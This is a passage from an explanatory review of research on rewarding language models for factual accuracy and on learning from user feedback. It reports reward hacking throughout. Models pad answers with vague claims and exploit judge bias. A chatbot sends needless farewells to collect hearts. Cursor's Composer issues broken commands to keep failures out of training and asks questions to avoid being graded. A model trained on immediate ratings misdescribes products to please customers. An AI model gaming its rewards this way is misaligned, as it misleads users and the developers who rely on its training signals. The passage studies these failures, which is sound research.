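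| 1 | 0.9 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training with the graded reward makes the answer with one false claim more likely, because that answer scores above average, while training with the all-or-nothing reward reinforces only the answer without errors.

A model can also raise a graded score by padding its answer. If an answer with eight true claims and two false ones gains ten safe, general claims, its score rises from 0.8 to 0.9, although both errors remain. The all-or-nothing reward stays at 0 until the errors are gone. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model trained with the graded reward drifted towards vague, general statements.

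The two rewards differed in more than strictness, so the researchers tested three intermediate versions. The first converted VeriScore to pass or fail with a cut-off at 0.5, and answer quality still suffered. The second measured the share of claims that no document contradicted, and the model responded with true but less relevant statements. In the third, Qwen3-32B rated the whole answer from 0 to 10, and the model being trained exploited the judge's bias toward certain styles. The full benefit therefore required checking the whole answer and grading it strictly.

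A graded reward can work if it includes a test of relevance. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B at Meta with a reward of F/(T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T the total number. The share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. In an early experiment, the model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. When the researchers added a bonus of 0.1 for any answer that a judge preferred to the original model's, the new answers were preferred 54.4% of the time, and 68.1% of claims were still supported. The graded reward in *Train for Truth* appears to have had no such bonus.

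*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) discourages padding by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for every claim. With a penalty of 0.3, a correct claim adds a net 0.7 and a wrong one subtracts 0.3, so a claim is worth including only if it has more than a 30% chance of being right. The answer must also meet minimum scores for relevance.

A later paper, *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), found little difference between the graded and the all-or-nothing reward, using a score that rises with both the share and the number of supported claims. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 before training, 65.2 after training with the graded reward and 65.8 with the all-or-nothing reward. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5 to 68.0 with the graded reward and 68.1 with the all-or-nothing reward. The score doesn't measure relevance, so it would miss the padding that counted against the graded reward.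 Still, the nearly unchanged Qwen3-8B scores suggest that much of that model's drop in false claims came with a loss of detail.

All-or-nothing grading also becomes less informative as answers get longer. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, 21% of answers with 30 claims have no errors, but only 0.6% of answers with 100 claims do. If the checker finds the errors, all eight attempts at a 100-claim answer will usually score 0, and the model will learn nothing from them.

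### Rewards from the model's internal activity

Searching the web for evidence on every claim is expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, replaced most of this work with probes in *Features as Rewards*. A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The idea is that these numbers contain information about whether a claim is true, even when the model states it confidently.

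The researchers used Google's Gemma-3-12B and four probes:

1. The first probe finds factual claims in the model's answer.
2. The second estimates whether each claim is a hallucination.
3. If it flags one, the program asks Gemma to keep, withdraw or correct the claim.
4. The other two probes score the withdrawals and corrections, and these scores supply the reward for training.

All four probes learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, so they still depend on an outside judge. But they spread the cost of its labels over a whole training run. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, roughly one-ninetieth of the estimated $344,000 it would have cost to have Gemini judge each correction.

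The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, which the researchers divide into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer prevent later errors | 35 |
| Corrections and withdrawals resolve the flagged claims | 13 |

If a developer releases the trained model without the probes, only the first part of the improvement remains. The second part, the other 48 points, requires the probes to run while the model is answering, and the headline figure also relies on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Much of the second part doesn't need the training. According to Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, inserting corrections written by the untrained Gemma prevented 24.9% of hallucinations later in the answers. This fits the finding that errors in long answers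 cluster, since a model that reads its own correction has one less mistake to build on.

The probes also caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and about 15% of their alarms were false. Of the hallucinations they caught, the model corrected 22%, withdrew 36% and handled the remaining 42% badly. Without inserted corrections, its answers contained about 63 claims on average, the same as before training, so it didn't become less informative.

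A model trained against a probe might keep making false claims but change its internal activity so that the probe no longer detects them. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read the text written by the model in training. The model could then raise its reward only by changing its words. After training, the reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activity as on the frozen copy's, so there was no sign of evasion. The researchers think longer training could still lead to it. A frozen copy also can't stop a model from finding wording for a false correction that the probe scores as true.

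Another problem is that Gemini both supplied the labels and graded the final results. If it consistently marks a certain false claim as true, the probes learn to do the same, and the evaluation counts this as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

Probes are also weakest on errors that a model has learned as facts. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) note that detectors based on internal activity treat false statements copied from the training data as certain. These errors resemble what Yona and colleagues call "honest mistakes".

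### Rewards for completeness

An answer can be entirely true and still leave out what the user needed. Rubrics, checklists of what a good answer should contain, can give credit for completeness. In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues proposed using rubrics as rewards in subjects without a verifier. Prasad and colleagues used a simple version, multiplying each probe's score by Gemma's ratings of whether the text was legible and on topic.

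*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate rubric for each question. Two language models each listed the points an answer should cover, and a third merged the lists and marked which points were required. An answer that covers four of five required points gets a coverage score of 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64. Optional points count only if the answer covers all the required ones.

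The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with different rewards. The support reward was 1 if a judge found every factual sentence supported and 0 otherwise. The mixed reward gave a weight of 0.5 to support, 0.4 to coverage and 0.1 to whether a judge preferred the answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Answers with full support | Coverage | Claims per answer | Win rate in creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
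| Before training | 21% | 46% | 16 | 21% |
| Support only | 41% | 33% | 12 | 11% |
| Coverage only | 10% | 55% | 36 | 38% |
| Mixed | 27% | 50% | 25 | 29% |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of answers in which every statement was supported, but the answers left out more of what the question required. In early runs with a second model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, responses got shorter within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a penalty for very short ones. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect, because a model can cover a point with a false statement.

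The mixed reward improved on the original model in every column, though it achieved only a small part of the gain in support. The right balance between accuracy and completeness depends on the use. A lawyer may want a short answer with no false citations, while someone planning a trip may prefer more suggestions and tolerate a few errors.

None of these rewards helped Qwen3-4B write biographies from memory, and the training didn't supply the facts it lacked about its subjects. After training with each reward, fewer than 1% of its biographies were free of unsupported statements.

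### What automatic checks can't settle

A checker has to decide how to label a claim that its sources neither support nor contradict. Min and colleagues looked at 30 claims from Perplexity, a chatbot with web search, that annotators had marked as unsupported. In 23% of cases, no sentence contradicted the claim, but it was missing from a page where they would have expected it. One such claim was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity. The annotators were wrong about another claim, that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia did confirm it, but only on the newspaper's page. Wikipedia itself was wrong in one of the 30 cases.

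When no saved page mentions a claim, counting the claim as an error discourages the model from making true statements about obscure subjects. *Train for Truth* instead counts such claims as correct, so a model can earn the full reward with an invented detail. Chen, Asai and colleagues found the pages by searching for the contents of an existing answer to the question, so the pages are less likely to cover details that appear only in the new answer. Both rules work worst for obscure facts, which models are most likely to get wrong.

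A language model used as the judge makes its own mistakes. In *Train for Truth*, the judge was a larger model from the same family as the models in training, so it may share their factual errors. The retrieved passages help only if the judge relies on them. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each verdict depends on the key evidence and gives less weight to verdicts that hardly depend on it.

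Judges can also reward the wrong qualities. When Chen, Asai and colleagues used a language model's rating of overall quality as the reward, the share of wrong claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, because the judge gave more weight to detail. A judge from another company would be less likely to make the same factual errors as the model, but it could still favor long, confident answers.

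Advice is even harder to check. FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether a source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that sources don't conflict. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they largely meet these conditions. Suppose someone asks what to take for back pain, and a chatbot recommends ibuprofen at the usual dose. A checker would find good sources for every claim in the answer, but the advice could be harmful if the user has kidney disease and hasn't mentioned it. The checker couldn't find that fact on any web page. The user might mention it in the next message, or discover the problem only after taking the drug.

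## How can users' reactions be turned into training?

Suppose the person with back pain replies, "I can't take ibuprofen, I have kidney disease." The developer gets this feedback almost for free. Popular chatbots and programming tools also collect hearts, thumbs-down ratings and edited code. Developers have used this material to train models to predict users' reactions, and have also trained models on the wording of users' next messages and on what users accept or rewrite. Most published tests measure whether people or automated judges prefer the retrained model's answers, or whether it follows instructions better, so they provide little direct evidence about hallucinations.

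### What users leave behind

Ratings and reactions are easy to interpret but rare. Users put a heart on about 0.1% of messages in Meta's chatbot, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

Follow-up messages contain feedback much more often. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) took 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models, and removed the offensive and non-English ones. They found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations.

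| Type of feedback | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased request | The user asks the same thing in other words | 37 |
| Request for something missing | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Complaint with a correction | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Complaint without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

A model can learn more from some of these types than from others. If a chatbot gives a wrong birthday, "That's incorrect" rules out one date and leaves 364, while a correction supplies the right one. But many corrections are about what the user wanted rather than facts.

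A language model then searched the whole collection and extracted about 174,000 cases of feedback, with roughly 15 negative cases for every positive one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues find the imbalance unsurprising, since users can get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but not by thanking it. However, in the hand-labelled conversations, only 43% of the passages the model flagged were real feedback.

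Estimates of how common feedback is depend heavily on what counts as feedback. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. About 82% expressed no explicit judgement, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every turn of 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Its definition of feedback included requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", because these imply that the first answer was incomplete.

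Programming tools get a reaction to nearly every suggestion, because the user either accepts it or keeps typing. The code editor Cursor handles over 400 million requests for suggestions a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. Edits are more informative than acceptance, because the code a programmer finally keeps shows what the tool should have written. Leaving a chat is harder to interpret, since the user may have found the answer or given up.

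### Predicting hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts as their training signal partly because hearts correlated with users coming back. New users whose first-day reactions had a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up ratings, the figure was 5%.

Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict whether a user would react to a message with a heart. Its training set had a million examples, 100,000 of which had received a heart. When Meta tested ten versions of its chatbot on real users, this reward model's average scores closely tracked the changes in the rate of hearts (a correlation of 0.95).

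The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot with three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They varied only the weight on hearts and tried each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score in offline tests | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
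| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are small in absolute terms because hearts are rare. A 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The 9.7% gain is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

The last row of the table shows reward hacking. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one in the training data. The version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye even when nobody wanted to leave. When one user kept typing gibberish, it answered each message with good wishes and another farewell. Lowering the weight reduced the problem. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer scores highly for helpfulness.

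The live test did not measure factual accuracy, so a higher rate of hearts is not evidence of fewer hallucinations. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style. The trained chatbots became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship advice and casual conversation.

### Predicting complaints

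Peng and colleagues built a reward model from follow-up messages instead. A language model sorted the messages by how satisfied the user seemed. After dropping the neutral ones, the researchers had 186,000 examples on a four-level scale: rejection (1), correction of an error (2), positive engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4). The reward model estimates the probability that a response will exceed each of the first three levels and adds these up:

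R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

Here y is the level of the user's reaction. The reward is the expected level, so if the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6.

This reward model was better than conventional ones at recognising correct answers. RM-Bench Hard tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers when length and style are misleading. The 8-billion-parameter version did so in 69.7% of cases, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On PPE Correctness, another test of this ability, it led by only 65.6% to 64.4%, and on the general test RewardBench it scored well below the best models.

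The difference from Meta's reward model is probably because users often give hearts to farewells and emotional conversations, while their follow-up messages include explicit corrections. Peng and colleagues then used their reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B. Its score rose from 83.6% to 87.9% on primary-school maths problems and from 48.0% to 48.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The gain was larger on Arena Hard, where a judge compares the quality of answers, with the score rising from 55.7% to 63.5%. These results include some evidence that the model's answers became more correct, but no test counted false statements in open-ended answers.

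Users also complain when a model rightly refuses a sensitive request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, about one in 325. With these corrections, the smaller version of their reward model preferred the justified refusal in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without them. Users may well complain about an honest "I don't know" too, and if developers treat those complaints as evidence of a bad answer, they will train the model to guess.

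### Learning from the next message

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models on about 8,400 examples of positive feedback from conversations, without a separate reward model. A human rater preferred the trained models' answers to the originals' in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the originals had been pretrained and not yet trained as assistants, so they were easy to improve on. The test also measured preference rather than accuracy.

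Praise can reward the wrong behaviour too. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised models for complying with harmful requests, so the researchers focused on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers to address users' complaints, then trained the older model Vicuna-7B on the new versions. With complaints from WildChat, Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, rose from 6.09 to 6.86. But its score on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions from real users, fell from 26.0 to 23.4. Training Vicuna instead on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to randomly chosen requests, without any user feedback, raised the WildBench score to 28.7. A GPT-4 judge rated the answers in both tests, so these scores don't measure factual accuracy alone either.

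In March 2026, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, proposed a way to learn from the follow-up without writing a new answer. A program shows the model the original request together with the user's next message and an instruction to use that message as guidance. It then calculates how probable each token of the old answer is under this prompt and compares the result with the token's original probability:

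Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ]

- **yᵢ** is the i-th token of the answer, and **y₁…yᵢ₋₁** are the tokens before it.
- **x** is the conversation up to the answer.
- **o** is the user's next message.
- **π** is the probability that the model gives the token.

Training lowers the token's probability if Aᵢ is negative, meaning the token is less likely given the user's message, and raises it if Aᵢ is positive.

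In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet.", and the user complains that they asked for only YES or NO. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Token | Original probability | Probability given the complaint | Aᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
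| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

The comma gets by far the largest penalty because the answer should have stopped there. "YES" gets a small boost. The method handles this piece of credit assignment without anyone marking which part of the answer was at fault. If the next message is unrelated, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4 after the model has drafted an email, the values stay close to zero and the model hardly changes.

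Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a subset selected for feedback. The table shows two of them.

| Test | What it measures | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | A judge's preference | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| IFEval | Instruction-following | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | Maths and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
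| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | Writing quality | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

When trained on randomly chosen WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and 0.6 on IFEval, and its MMLU-Pro score barely changed. Of the three benchmarks, MMLU-Pro comes closest to testing factual accuracy, but it doesn't measure how often a model invents an answer when it could abstain.

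The method's mathematics also suggests that it trains for user satisfaction rather than truth. Under idealised assumptions, the values of Aᵢ for a whole answer add up to the user's unstated reward for that answer, minus a normalising term. Suppose a user wrongly insists that *The Dark Side of the Moon* came out in 1974. If that reply lowers the probability the model assigns to its correct answer, 1973, training will make that answer less likely in future conversations too. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself separate well-meant signals from adversarial ones.

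### Learning from accepted and edited code

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the training with a simplified reward:

- 0.75 for an accepted suggestion
- −0.25 for a rejected suggestion
- 0 for showing nothing

If a user accepts a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The arithmetic is the same as for abstention rewards, with the penalty for an error set at a third of the reward for success.

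The training method needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, because reactions to an older version don't show how the new one behaves. Cursor therefore releases an updated model and collects data for the next update within about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the improvement came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

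This shows that users' reactions can teach a model when to hold back. But programmers can accept code with a bug in it, so acceptance doesn't show that the code is correct. Acceptance rates also depend on what a tool offers. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a heavy focus on acceptance could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters remain in the code.

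In March 2026, Cursor described similar training for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version every five hours. In a live comparison, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These figures again measure acceptance and satisfaction, although lasting edits are probably a better sign of working code than a keystroke.

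Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties:

- Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer began to issue broken commands, which kept the failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples.
- Part of the reward depended on the quality of edits, and code that Composer never wrote couldn't lower it. Composer therefore asked clarifying questions in place of risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

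The second case resembles the language models that stopped answering when training penalised errors. A clarifying question is useful when a request is ambiguous, but a model can also use one to avoid being judged. Cursor still uses automatic tests alongside user feedback. To train its later agent, Composer 2.5, it also removes features from existing software, has the agent rebuild them and checks the result with the software's tests.

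A rejection shows only that a suggestion was unwelcome, but a user's own edits can supply a better version. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used such edits to train a code completion model at the Chinese company Tencent. Their program records the code before and after the cursor when the tool makes a suggestion. It waits until the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, then saves the code that is now between those two parts. A language model shortens this code to what the user needed at the time, and further checks remove faulty code and passwords. The completion model then learns to produce the remaining code directly.

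With 50,000 such examples, the acceptance rate among Tencent Cloud's developers rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months, as the researchers improved their system. Among users outside the company, the rate was 37.55% with the new model and 25.01% with the old one, so the model had learned more than Tencent's house style. In a separate test with Python code, performance tended to improve as the researchers increased the training set from 30,000 to 200,000 examples.

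Echo measured acceptance and the share of code written by the tool, not whether the code was correct. It trains the model to imitate the user's final code and doesn't use the rejected suggestion as a negative example, so some of the gain may come simply from having more relevant examples. Dong and colleagues warn that the final code may be a quick workaround. They also expect difficulties with tasks that last days or weeks, because it is hard to tell which suggestion contributed to the result.

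### Deciding what to learn from a message

A single message can contain several kinds of feedback. A user might correct a fact, point out that the answer is too long, ask for an analogy with a kitchen and then request an unrelated poem. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, argue that a model shouldn't learn from all of these in the same way. Their method, SLIFT, has the original model split each message into parts and assign each part to one of three groups:

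- **Fix**: something that every fully valid answer to the original request must satisfy, such as a correct fact or a length limit the user had set.
- **Spec**: an optional refinement, such as the kitchen analogy. An answer can be fully valid without it.
- **Null**: anything that provides no reliable guidance for the original request, such as the poem.

In real conversations from WildChat, Qwen3-8B assigned 19% of the parts to Fix, 43% to Spec and 38% to Null. If a developer trained on every part the same way, the model might start using kitchen analogies with people who never wanted them.

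SLIFT therefore trains two small sets of extra weights, called adapters. The first learns from Fix parts, using the log-ratio method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, and changes the model's default answers. The second learns from Spec parts. It takes the request and the default answer as input, then either leaves the answer unchanged or outputs instructions for the first adapter to refine it. Null parts have no positive effect on training.

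Li and colleagues tested these choices by removing them one at a time from a version of Ministral3-14B trained on real feedback. The scores before training can be calculated from the gains they report.

| Version | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Full method | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| Whole message assigned to one group | 67.9 | 65.2 |
| Fix and Spec parts train the same adapter | 67.6 | 64.6 |
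| Spec parts discarded | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| No training examples of leaving an answer alone | 57.6 | 64.1 |

Separating the two kinds of update adds about two points on each test. Leaving out the examples that need no change hurts performance most, because the second adapter then changes answers that already follow the instructions.

The gains are in instruction-following and preference. On MMLU-Pro, the score fell by only 0.1 points, and the second adapter changed no answers. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the training conversations, few of which involve the kind of knowledge MMLU-Pro tests.

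Their data are also a reason to be cautious about experiments with simulated users. A language model judged whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific, actionable and supported by a diagnosis of the problem. Simulated feedback met all four criteria in 97.0% of cases and real feedback in 50.4%. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that a model can adapt to one user's preferred style within about 50 interactions, but their users were simulated, so adapting to real people may take longer.

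SLIFT's sorting step could make factual corrections more useful by separating them from matters of taste. But the model that sorts the feedback doesn't look up whether a correction is true, so a user's confident mistake can still end up in the Fix group and change the default answer for everyone.

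## What can be done when the evidence arrives late?

A user can tell immediately that a chatbot's answer is too long, but may not know for months whether it is right. Someone who asks whether they can deduct the cost of a home office finds out when the tax office processes their return. Someone who asks what is causing a rash learns more when a treatment works or fails. This delayed feedback could reveal errors that neither the user nor an automatic checker can spot when the answer is given.

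Developers have trouble using late evidence for three reasons. A user who never complains may have received a right answer or may not have discovered the mistake. Many things besides the answer also affect the outcome; a rash, for example, can clear up despite bad advice. And by the time the evidence arrives, the developer may have replaced the model that gave the answer.

### What silence means

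Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong. Users eventually complain about half of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. Complaints take 30 days on average, with exponentially distributed delays, so the share of wrong answers that have drawn a complaint by day t is:

c = 0.5 × (1 − e^(−t/30))

The chance that an answer without a complaint is wrong is then:

P(wrong | silence) = 0.1(1 − c) / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − c))

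| Day | Wrong answers that have drawn a complaint | Silent answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 14% | 8.7% |
| 30 | 32% | 7.1% |
| 90 | 48% | 5.5% |
| 365 | 50% | 5.3% |

A developer who treated ten days of silence as approval would label 86% of the wrong answers as right. Waiting a year nearly halves the chance that an unreported answer is wrong. Waiting longer barely reduces it further, because nobody will ever report the remaining errors.

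Advertisers have a similar problem because purchases can come long after a click. In a dataset from the advertising company Criteo, about 59% of conversions (purchases or other desired actions) happened on the first day and the rest were spread over a long period, according to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022). Waiting 30 days for every result leaves a model out of date, but it becomes biased if it counts every click that hasn't yet led to a conversion as a failure.

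The remedy that Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed is to estimate the outcome and the delay together. Let p be the probability that a click ever leads to a purchase and 1/λ the average delay. With exponential delays, the two possible observations have these likelihoods:

- a purchase after d days: p × λe^(−λd)
- no purchase after t days: (1 − p) + p × e^(−λt)

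A program looks for the values of p and λ that make the full set of observations most likely. Silence hardly counts as evidence at first, but it counts almost fully as a failure once it has lasted much longer than the usual delay.

The joint model could correct for complaints about the chatbot that haven't arrived yet. A simple count on day 10 gives a complaint rate of 1.4%, while the model can recover the eventual rate of 5%. But it can't recover the error rate of 10%, because the same complaints would also fit a chatbot that was wrong 5% of the time and whose users reported every error. Advertisers don't have this problem, because the purchase is the outcome they want to measure.

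To distinguish the two chatbots, somebody has to check a random sample of silent answers. Among 1,000 that were a year old, an expert would find about 53 errors if they came from the first chatbot and none if they came from the second.

### How much delay slows learning

Even when every verdict eventually arrives, a learner makes avoidable mistakes while it waits. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) calculates the loss from waiting as regret, the reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the best fixed option. This loss depends mainly on the largest number of verdicts outstanding at any time.

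If each option's results follow a stable pattern, delay only adds to the regret:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ × Gᵢ

Here Δᵢ is how much worse option i is, on average, than the best one, and Gᵢ is the largest number of verdicts on option i that are outstanding at any one time. Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a chatbot, one wrong on 10% of questions and the other on 15%. The service answers 1,000 questions a day and each verdict takes 30 days, so at most about 30,000 verdicts are outstanding. The delay therefore adds at most 0.05 × 30,000 = 1,500 wrong answers, however long the service runs.

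If the results can change in the way that is worst for the learner, delay multiplies the bound instead. Joulani and colleagues' method runs several copies of the learner, each of which waits for the verdict on its last choice before making another. When regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of choices, this multiplies the bound by √(G + 1), or about 173 for 30,000 outstanding verdicts.

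The first result is encouraging for advice on stable subjects, but it assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. Complaints violate this assumption because right answers never draw them. The theorem is also limited to choosing from a fixed list of options, which is much simpler than adjusting billions of weights.

### Predicting the outcome from early signs

A developer can also use early signs to predict a late outcome, much as medical researchers use cholesterol levels to predict heart disease. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes how the streaming service Spotify does this for podcasts. Spotify scores a recommendation by multiplying the probability that a listener tries the show by the number of days they are then expected to play it over 60 days. A show that 3% of people try and then play on 12 days scores 0.36, higher than the 0.20 for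 a show that 5% try and play on 4 days.

A new show doesn't have 60 days of data yet, so the researchers' method learns from older shows how listening on each day relates to the 60-day total, and it updates its prediction for the new show daily. They compared this with simpler methods in simulations based on real listening data. A method that used only whether people came back the next day did badly and didn't catch up. A method that used only the full 60-day result did about as badly until day 60. Updating predictions daily worked almost as well as having every outcome immediately.

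Without what it had learned from older shows, the method did no better than waiting. A chatbot developer would likewise need past answers with known outcomes before early signs, such as follow-up questions, could predict the outcomes of new answers. Spotify also wants people to keep listening, so listening directly measures success, but a user's return to a chatbot is much weaker evidence that its last answer was true.

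### Showing raters the consequences

If the real outcome is too slow or too dangerous to wait for, a developer can simulate it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out. The advice itself influences that prediction, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by making a product sound better than it is. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the rater sees a simulated consequence of following the advice before rating it.

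In the main experiment, a customer chooses among three products and has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table with each product's price and eight features, but the customer has to ask. Llama 3.1 70B plays the customer, simulates the outcome and picks which of two chatbots gave better service. The researchers used 10,000 such comparisons to train smaller Llama models.

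They measured the customer's real benefit, or utility, as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

Training Llama 2 7B on immediate ratings led it to please customers but harm them. On a scale from −1 to 1, its average rating reached 0.97 while its utility fell to −0.71. Training with hindsight produced a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher utility, 0.18. In one example, none of three televisions had 8K resolution. The model trained on immediate ratings described two of them as 8K, while the model trained with hindsight correctly answered that none were.

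Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of two versions of Llama 3 8B. Participants rated the service on a five-point scale before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
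| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were practically the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better model.

The training also affected hallucinations outside the shop. On four kinds of hallucination task in the test suite TrustLLM, Llama 3 8B's average accuracy was 44% before training, 43% after training on immediate ratings and 50% after training with hindsight. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognises hallucinated answers, the figures were 57%, 50% and 58%, so hindsight mainly avoided the drop in accuracy that immediate ratings caused.

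A simulated outcome can be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that such mistakes do limited harm because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. When they used the small chatbot's own model as the simulator, utility was still 0.12. Their argument about incentives is good, but it doesn't address errors that the chatbot and the simulator share. If both wrongly treat a home office as deductible, the simulated tax office will accept the deduction.

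The simulation must also run far enough ahead. The paper's theorem implies that if each step counts 10% less than the one before, ten steps of hindsight leave out 31% of what could be at stake, and fifty steps leave out 0.5%.

### Forecasts that events can grade

Real events can correct a belief that every model shares. They are easiest to use for forecasts, because a question such as "Will this candidate win?" eventually has a clear answer that doesn't depend on the model.

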